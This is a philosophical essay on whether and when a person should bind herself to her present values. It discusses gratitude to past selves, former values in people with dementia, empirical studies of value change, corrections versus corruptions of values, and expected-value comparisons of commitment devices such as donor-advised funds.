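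Pettigrew discusses the weights in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post that draws on his book of the same name. He thinks the present self must give some weight to future selves because its decisions affect them, though it may give itself a bit more. That reason doesn't apply to past selves, whose experiences the present self can't change. But they may have made sacrifices that put it where it is, and he suggests that it may owe them gratitude. He accepts that this leaves the exact weights open, so it could be rational either to adopt or not to.

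The appeal to gratitude has some force. If the runner is healthy at fifty, it is partly because her younger self got up at six for twenty years. But people can be grateful to someone without adopting their values. A woman whose parents worked double shifts to put her through law school owes them a lot, but probably not a career in law. The younger runner also mostly did what she loved, so it isn't clear that she made a sacrifice. The argument works better when the earlier self gave something up for a project that the later self could still complete or ruin. Someone who lived on very little for years to write a history of her village might owe it to her earlier self not to throw the manuscript away.

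Giving too much weight to the future self is also a problem, because the choice helps determine which future self will exist. Suppose a drug would make Pettigrew wildly enthusiastic about counting blades of grass. If his future self got all the weight, he should take the drug as long as the resulting enthusiast would be satisfied enough. He would be choosing like the hedonistic agent that rewrote its utility function to give everything the top score. Giving all the weight to the present self leads back to something like the present-aim theory. An intermediate weighting avoids both extremes, but it is hard to see what would make any particular one correct.

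The averages also assume that a 10 for one self means the same as a 10 for another. Doubling every number in one self's utility function doesn't change what that self prefers. But if we double the numbers only for the self who would be a parent, being a parent is worth 20 to him. With the second set of weights, adopting is then worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.2, which is more than 6.6. The verdict has changed even though no self's preferences have. Avoiding this requires a common scale for how much different selves care. Economists and philosophers have the same problem when they compare different people. Memory might help a little, since the runner can recall how much she minded missing a run and compare it with how much she minds losing sleep now. But she makes this comparison after her values have changed, and she may have forgotten how much running used to matter to her.

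It is even harder to know how much a future self will care. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences also teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way. Someone who has never been a parent may not be able to tell what parenthood would be like for him, so the 10 in the table could be little more than a guess.

Pettigrew also couldn't settle the matter by asking whether he would be glad afterwards. He imagines that a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get him to adopt a child. He comes to love the child so much that, when he finds out what the government did, he is glad of it. The government still seems to have wronged him. His later approval is sincere, but it comes from values that the manipulation gave him.

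### Values that a person can no longer reconsider

In most of these cases, the later self could think about the earlier self's values and decide against them. People with advanced dementia often can't, and unlike most people who sign psychiatric self-binding directives, they don't recover. Franklin-Hall describes Mr Amato, who is fairly content in a care home but walks around half-dressed and has little privacy. The staff leave things as they are because he doesn't seem to mind. His children do mind, because he used to consider privacy and propriety part of living with dignity.

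The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that such former values can still matter. He distinguished a person's interest in pleasant experiences from her "critical interests", which concern what makes her life genuinely better, such as achievements or close relationships. These depend partly on her own convictions. Dworkin thought that when someone no longer has a sense of her life as a whole, other people should go by the convictions she had before. Rebecca Dresser, who writes about law and medical ethics, had taken the opposite view in 1986, arguing that patients' interests depend on their current mental and physical capacities. She thought it was "nonsense" to claim that privacy or dignity affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

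They disagree about whether something can be good or bad for a person who can no longer care about it. People can apparently be harmed without feeling it, which supports Dworkin. In Nagel's example, a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, and he never finds out. But Jennifer Hawkins, whose view Franklin-Hall discusses, can agree that this man is worse off, because he would mind if he knew. Mr Amato can see that his door is open and isn't bothered, so the betrayed man's case doesn't show that Dworkin is right about dementia.

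Franklin-Hall thinks both sides are too sweeping. Dworkin's view can lead people to ignore what someone with dementia still values, such as the joy a Ms Bell takes in giving her family heirlooms to neighbours. Agnieszka Jaworska tries to avoid this by lowering Dworkin's threshold. On her view, a person's present outlook takes priority as long as she still cares about anything, and her former values count only after that. Franklin-Hall objects that this makes old values stop counting and later count again. Suppose that at eighty-five Ms Bell stops caring about keeping the heirlooms in the family, but she still cares about making people happy until she is eighty-eight. Then keeping them in the family would stop being in her interest at eighty-five and become so again at eighty-eight, though she hasn't thought about it in the meantime.

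Franklin-Hall proposes looking at each value separately. A former value loses its authority if the person gave it up while she could still understand why she had held it and could reconsider it. If an impairment took away that ability, she never revised the value, and it remains part of her own last view of what is good for her. One of Jaworska's examples is Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who thought it wrong to refuse life-saving treatment for any reason. Alzheimer's disease wore away his beliefs, and after his wife's death he says he is ready to die. Franklin-Hall thinks O'Connor's former convictions should still get some weight if he can no longer understand them. He contrasts this case with that of Don, who always meant to stay a bachelor and is now happily married with a child. Don finds his old outlook alien, but he can see what attracted him to it, so his old plan no longer has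 authority over him.

Franklin-Hall's reason is that values are partly judgements about what is good for oneself, and people make up their minds over time. Treating a person's values as judgements requires letting her later conclusions replace her earlier ones, because otherwise her reconsidering would never settle anything. He doesn't claim that later judgements are always wiser. If that were the reason for following them, other people could overrule a competent person whenever they thought her earlier views were more sensible.

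A former value can have authority without being decisive. When it conflicts with what the person cares about now, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining her as she was just before the impairment and asking what she would want if she could see how she lives now, sympathised with what she now cares about, and knew that she was about to take her impaired self's place. She might decide that the neighbours can have the heirlooms after all. Some former values deserve little weight to begin with, such as those of a man who despised old people and thought that nobody should care about his wishes once he was old.

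Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years, says she finds meaning in the present moment and doesn't base her identity on past events. Franklin-Hall takes this as a serious objection to making families the caretakers of someone's old values. He answers that what the person cares about now also counts in his view, and that many people in the early stages of dementia would be comforted to know their families will remember what mattered to them. Both points seem right, but families might still find it easier to respect the values they remember than the ones the person has now.

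On this account, the Russian's socialism no longer has any authority over him. He can explain what he used to believe and why, so his wife can't claim that she is protecting his interests by refusing to revoke the document. The same is true of the runner, though less obviously, because her interest faded while she was busy with other things and she may never have reconsidered it. Franklin-Hall says that this still counts as her own change of view as long as she could have thought about it and it makes sense to ask her why she stopped. One could object that being able to revise a value isn't the same as revising it, but if only deliberate revision counted, every enthusiasm a person let slip without thinking would keep its authority over her for life.

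## At what age, if any, should an agent fix its values?

A runner who wants her present goal to last has to act before she stops caring about it, but the same was true at every earlier age. Suppose that at twelve she wanted above all to win an Olympic medal, at twenty to see the world, and at forty to run every morning and bring up her daughter well. At each age she would rate highly a future in which she keeps her current goal, so by the argument for goal preservation she should protect it each time. She can't keep all three as her main goal, and the argument gives no way to choose between them, because its standard is whichever goal she has when she uses it.

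In practice, the first self with the means to bind the others would prevail. With enough money and legal help, the twelve-year-old might have kept the twenty-year-old from leaving the training track. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) argues that an earlier self has more power than a later one only because of the direction of time and causation, and that this doesn't justify using the power to stop the later self from living by her own principles. That seems right, since nobody thinks that deciding first entitles Brandt's six-year-old to get his way about the roller-coaster.

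If twelve is too young for the runner to bind herself because she will know more at forty, then forty is too young as well, since she will probably know more at fifty. By this reasoning she should never bind herself. A legal age of majority avoids the endless waiting, but it marks the age at which people are competent to run their own lives, and her twenty-year-old and forty-year-old selves have both passed it. If she is considering binding herself at twenty, she can ask whether she would like to live under rules she had written at twelve. If she wouldn't, she needs some reason to think that at forty she will feel differently about the rules she writes at twenty.

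### People who never change

Many people would be alarmed by an old woman who has had the same values since she was five, and would feel a little sorry for one who has had the same values since she was eighteen. But some people admire a man who says he has cared about the same things since he was twelve, and some prefer the ambitions of small children, who want to be astronauts, to those of adults who want a comfortable retirement. Small children can also be selfish and cruel, though, so adults who praise a child's values are probably picking out the ones they approve of as adults.

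The answer also depends on how general the values are. A general value, such as wanting to enjoy oneself, often lasts a lifetime without the person binding herself to it, and this is no cause for alarm.

Perhaps the old woman is alarming because she seems to have learned nothing in sixty years. We don't expect a five-year-old to change much in a day, because not much happens to her in that time. On this view, the right amount of change depends on how much a person has learned, and no age is special. This also explains how binding oneself to a goal could mean aiming for too little. A boy might promise himself at eleven never to give up his ambitions, then drop them at sixteen because they were too modest.

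Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, gives a reason to doubt that anyone could fix all their values at once. People have limited minds and keep meeting situations they had never thought about. A child has no view on whether to marry or whether wars can be just, and when she forms one, her values change. Ammann rejects the idea that the child held the adult view all along in a hidden form, because early leanings can develop in more than one direction. A child who hates violence could become a pacifist, or could decide that only a strong state with a monopoly on force can limit violence. So at any age, a person can fix at most the values she has by then.

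### How much values change

The case for binding also depends on how likely a person is to change, and people may be bad at judging this. In one study from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), 2,717 people aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and pleasure. Some, chosen at random, then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the others gave the ratings they expected to give in ten years. The researchers compared the predictions of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. People predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller at older ages but remained among people over fifty.

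A smaller study of 170 people tried to show that this mistake costs money. Some said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that nobody followed the same people to see how much they changed, so the older group might have exaggerated their past changes. Quoidbach and colleagues had checked this for personality against a survey of the same American adults taken about ten years apart, and found that remembered change was about as large as real change. But that survey used a different questionnaire, and they did not check values this way. Jarrett also thinks the concert comparison was unfair, since people know what became of their old favourite band and may already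 have seen it several times.

He also objects that the study could record an expected change as no change. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to care 2 points more about success in ten years or 2 points less. Her best single guess is that she will care as much as now, so the study would record a prediction of no change, though she expects to change by 2 points. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and people again predicted less change than others remembered. Later work suggests that some expectations of little change may be accurate. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but didn't expect to become more so, which roughly matches how those traits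 develop in most people.

Newer evidence that doesn't rely on people's memories of themselves also suggests that people underestimate change, though in personality rather than values. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. The respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. But in eight long-term surveys covering 166,971 people, average changes in these traits were comparable to, and often greater than, changes in income, health and life satisfaction. The Americans were judging people in general, however, and someone who underestimates how much others change could still be right about herself.

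Studies that follow people over time find that their values change a lot in adolescence. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2025) questioned 465 students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. They ranked the students by how much they cared about each value, and compared the first and last rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.30 for acting independently to 0.56 for obeying rules, where 1 would mean that no student had changed places.

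Adults change more slowly. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) used eleven years of data on 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. About half of the variation in their answers was between people, and the other half was between the same person's answers at different times. Some of the variation within people must come from passing moods and careless answers. Differences in people's steady trends over the years accounted for only 1 to 2.4 per cent of the total variation. The importance people gave to equality, freedom and peace rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation per decade, and their taste for excitement fell by slightly less. Change was fastest in early adulthood.

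The German evidence may reassure people who fear losing their ideals. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from their late twenties to their mid-forties in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* On a scale from 0 to 8, their concern for other people and the environment rose from 6.19 to 6.41. They also became more conventional, as their attachment to order, politeness and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16. Those who lost their ideals might have been more likely to drop out, but a representative German sample also came to care more about others with age. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* likewise reports that self-interest and materialism decline over time.

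Informal evidence about effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money or careers, looks less reassuring. One of them reviewed 38 people he knew from his first year in the movement. Of the 16 who had been giving about half their income, or a comparable share of their time, nine were still doing so five years later. Of the 22 whose commitment was around 10 per cent, eight were still keeping it. In total, 21 of the 38, or 55 per cent, had drifted from their commitments. But he relied on his own judgement and included only people he knew well enough to assess. In another informal count, of 17 people who had helped to found one of the movement's organisations, only about a quarter had drifted after six and a half years.

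Both counts measured what people did, which isn't quite the same as what they valued. A new parent may give less because of the mortgage but still care about strangers as much as before. The peace activists only reported what they valued, and some may have stopped going to demonstrations years earlier. Someone who wants to make sure she keeps donating therefore has more reason to worry than someone who only wants to keep caring.

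None of these studies shows an age at which values stop changing. They do suggest that binding would make the most difference early in adult life, when values change fastest. But that is also when a person has had the least time to find out whether her values are any good. By sixty she may have more reason to trust them, but they are less likely to change anyway.

### Corrections and corruptions

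The runner would be less worried about changing if she knew that she would change for the better. Ammann distinguishes three ways in which values change, which at least show how much of the earlier outlook is left:

- In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one. Anna used to eat meat, then came to think that animals matter morally and became a vegetarian.
- In development, a person adds a value without giving one up. Bob goes on valuing courage and comes to value compassion too.
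- In refinement, a value becomes more detailed. Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people in other ways.

A person's earlier self usually has less reason to object to a change that keeps her old values. But replacing, adding and refining values can each go well or badly. Anna could later replace her concern for animals with indifference. Bob could add a love of gambling that leaves him little money to help others. Clara could refine honesty until it permits every lie she finds convenient. We need a further test to tell corrections from corruptions, and people have suggested several.

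One possible test of whether a change in values is an improvement is whether it came from new information. Anna might have changed after learning how farmers keep pigs, whereas the runner's indifference would come from long hours at work. But facts change what someone values only if she already cares about something that makes them relevant. A man who comes to value money above honesty after learning how rich swindlers get has also learned something true. We call Anna's change a correction and his a corruption because we already think that suffering matters more than getting rich.

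Another test is whether the person would endorse the change both before and after it. If the runner at forty would be happy to see running give way to more time with her daughter, and at fifty she is glad that it did, it is hard to see who could object. The test is good for recognising harmless changes, but it would reject many of the most important corrections. A young man brought up to despise foreigners, for example, may not want to stop. Requiring his consent means he keeps his starting values unless he already wants to change them, so the test itself relies on a judgement about how much continuity matters.

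People also distrust changes that someone else engineered, such as Pettigrew's love for a child whom a government manipulated him into adopting. Lies and threats are clear cases. Choosing which true facts to show someone is harder to classify, since both advertisers and good teachers do it. When the runner's father took her along at six, he didn't ask whether she wanted to become a runner, but most people wouldn't call that manipulation. Their judgment relies on a view about which kinds of influence respect a person. A change can also be regrettable even if nobody caused it on purpose, as when tiredness wears away an interest.

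The most promising test is whether the earlier self would accept the change if she knew everything the later self knows and had time to think about it. This allows for learning, but the later self's approval isn't enough to make a change a correction. If the young man who despises foreigners came to respect them, that might count as a correction, because he might change his mind if he really knew some. But a committed sadist could learn every fact about his victims and still prefer to hurt them. To call his reform a correction, we would have to judge it by values he doesn't have.

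This test may not give a single answer either. Ammann's child who hates violence could accept pacifism after one set of books and experiences, and support a strong state after another. Some knowledge also comes only through an experience that changes the person, as may be true of becoming a parent. A fully informed earlier self would then already have changed, so her approval would not be independent of the change.

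By most of the tests, the runner's loss of interest would be a corruption. Their results would conflict if the job also gave her quiet mornings with her daughter and she came to prefer those.

### When binding is worth its cost

We can put the possibility of correction into the comparison between binding and staying free. Suppose that keeping a goal is worth 100 to the runner and losing it is worth 20. There is a 0.3 chance that she will change, and a reliable way of binding herself costs 10. If every change would be a loss:

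Binding: 100 − 10 = 90

Not binding: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76

She should bind herself. Now suppose that a third of possible changes are corrections. Following a correction is worth 130, because she would find something better than her present goal. Blocking one leaves her with 40, because she would be stuck with a goal that wasn't worth as much as she thought. The chance of a correction is 0.1 and the chance of a corruption is 0.2, so:

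Binding: 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 − 10 = 84

Not binding: 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 130 = 87

She should now stay free, though two-thirds of the possible changes would still be for the worse.

The break-even point is easy to find. Binding saves her 80 whenever it blocks a corruption (100 instead of 20), and costs her 90 whenever it blocks a correction (40 instead of 130). Let p be the chance of a change and q the share of changes that are corrections. Binding is worthwhile if:

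p × [(1 − q) × 80 − q × 90] > 10

With p at 0.3, q must therefore be below about 0.27. If q is above 0.47, binding does more harm than good on average, so it isn't worthwhile even if it is free.

The decision also depends on p, the chance of change. If a third of changes are corrections, binding becomes worthwhile again once p is above about 0.43. The two informal counts of effective altruists give 55 and 25 per cent, one above this threshold and one below it. So two people who agreed about everything else would make different decisions about binding if they relied on different counts.

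Better surveys could improve the estimate of p but couldn't establish q, because researchers would first have to decide which changes were improvements. The figure of 130 also depends on her already caring about finding something better than her present goal. If she scored every future only by how much running it contained, no change of goal could be worth more than keeping it, and q would be zero by definition. The symmetry between ages applies here too, since at forty she may see the loss of her Olympic ambitions as an improvement, though she might have called it a corruption at twelve.

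### Binding for a while, or binding the method

A person doesn't have to choose between a lifelong commitment and none. She could bind herself for a set period, or make herself wait and get a second opinion before giving up a goal. Using the same numbers, with a third of changes being corrections, and some guesses about how well each arrangement works and what it costs:

| Arrangement | Corruptions blocked | Corrections blocked | Cost | Expected value |
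|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0 | 87 |
| Full binding | All | All | 10 | 84 |
| Binding for half the time | All, for half the time | All, for half the time | 5 | 85.5 |
| Delay and second opinion that tell good changes from bad | Half | None | 3 | 92 |
| Delay and second opinion that can't tell them apart | Half | Half | 3 | 87.5 |

Halving the period only gives the average of full binding and no binding. A set period does better if she has learned something by its end, such as whether the new job has ended her interest in running or only tired her out.

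The delay and second opinion work best, as long as she can use them to tell the two kinds of change apart. A delay is a good way to expose passing moods, but it can't show whether a lasting change is for the better. A second opinion might, depending on whom she asks. Her friends at the running club may see every loss of interest as corruption, while her new colleagues may see it as growing up.

She could also leave the goal open to change and bind herself only to a way of revising it. She might write down which reasons for giving up running she would accept, such as an injury or a better use of the time, and which she wouldn't, such as being busy. She would then have to check her reasons against the list before stopping. Or she could keep a diary of why running matters to her and read it every year to see whether the reasons still persuade her.

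People who give to charity can do something similar with a donor-advised fund, an account whose money they can't take back but can later direct to a charity of their choice. A donor can't later spend the money on a fancier wedding, but she can change her mind about whether malaria or animal welfare matters more. She also can't take the money back if she concludes, correctly or not, that her own family needs it more.

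Binding oneself to a method of revising goals is often easier to defend than binding oneself to a goal, because selves who want different things can agree on a method. The runner might accept at both twenty and forty that nobody should give up an important project in a bad week. But preferring one method to another is also a value, and it can change. A teenager may trust strong feeling over long deliberation, and in middle age she may do the reverse. If she locks in her method as a teenager, she gains an unearned advantage over her later self, like the twelve-year-old with the lawyer.

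### Whether binding treats the later self as an opponent

Some people think that all commitment devices are uncooperative towards one's later self, and that we should be as suspicious of them as of attempts to trap other people. A person who binds herself assumes that if she changes, it will be for a bad reason. She can't think of a good reason now, but that shows only that she hasn't found one yet, since if she had, she might have changed already. If all we knew about someone was that she had been keen on a plan and three years later thought it a mistake, we would probably trust her later opinion.

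This objection is fair when applied to opinions, because people usually have more evidence later. It is weaker when the person has the same evidence but wants something different. It also doesn't apply to everyone who binds herself. A woman may expect to go on believing that she should help strangers, but to find it harder each year to spend less on herself than her friends do. If she sets up a monthly donation, she helps her later self do what that self will still think is right. The objection fits better when she expects to stop believing that she should help strangers and wants the money to go to them anyway.

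Viganò describes how a person can pursue a goal without treating their later self unfairly. She thinks that a person's present and future selves are equally entitled to live by their own principles. So the present self may follow a long-term plan, but must protect what anyone needs to change direction, such as health, an adequate education and some income. In her example, a young athlete who wants to turn professional may specialise, but should get enough education to do something else if she later regrets the choice. If the athlete does change her mind, Viganò thinks that she may drop the plan, and that carrying on would be inauthentic.

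Viganò adapts this from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that children have a right to an open future, which their parents can violate by closing off important options too early. Feinberg didn't extend the right to an adult's later self, because he thought an adult's present autonomy takes priority even over her probable future good. Viganò replies that a later self is like a child in one respect, since neither can defend her interests when someone else makes the decision. The comparison is imperfect because a parent closes off options for another person, whereas the athlete will live with her own choice. Many worthwhile goals also require giving up others for good, but Viganò asks her only to keep the means of choosing a different life, not to keep every option open.

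By this standard, the runner may pay for a year's club membership in advance or promise her daughter a race next spring, but she may not agree to forfeit most of her future income if she ever stops running. She would have had the same freedom at twelve and at twenty, because the standard doesn't depend on her age. It assumes that her selves at different times have equal claims, which someone devoted enough to a cause might reject. A woman who thinks her savings could prevent several deaths from malaria may not see why her later self's freedom to choose should come before those lives.

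She could also try to persuade her later self instead of forcing her. Some people write letters for themselves to read in ten years, explaining what they care about and why. A letter leaves the later self free to disagree, and it might remind her of a good reason she had forgotten. But she may also remember exactly how she felt and still not care.
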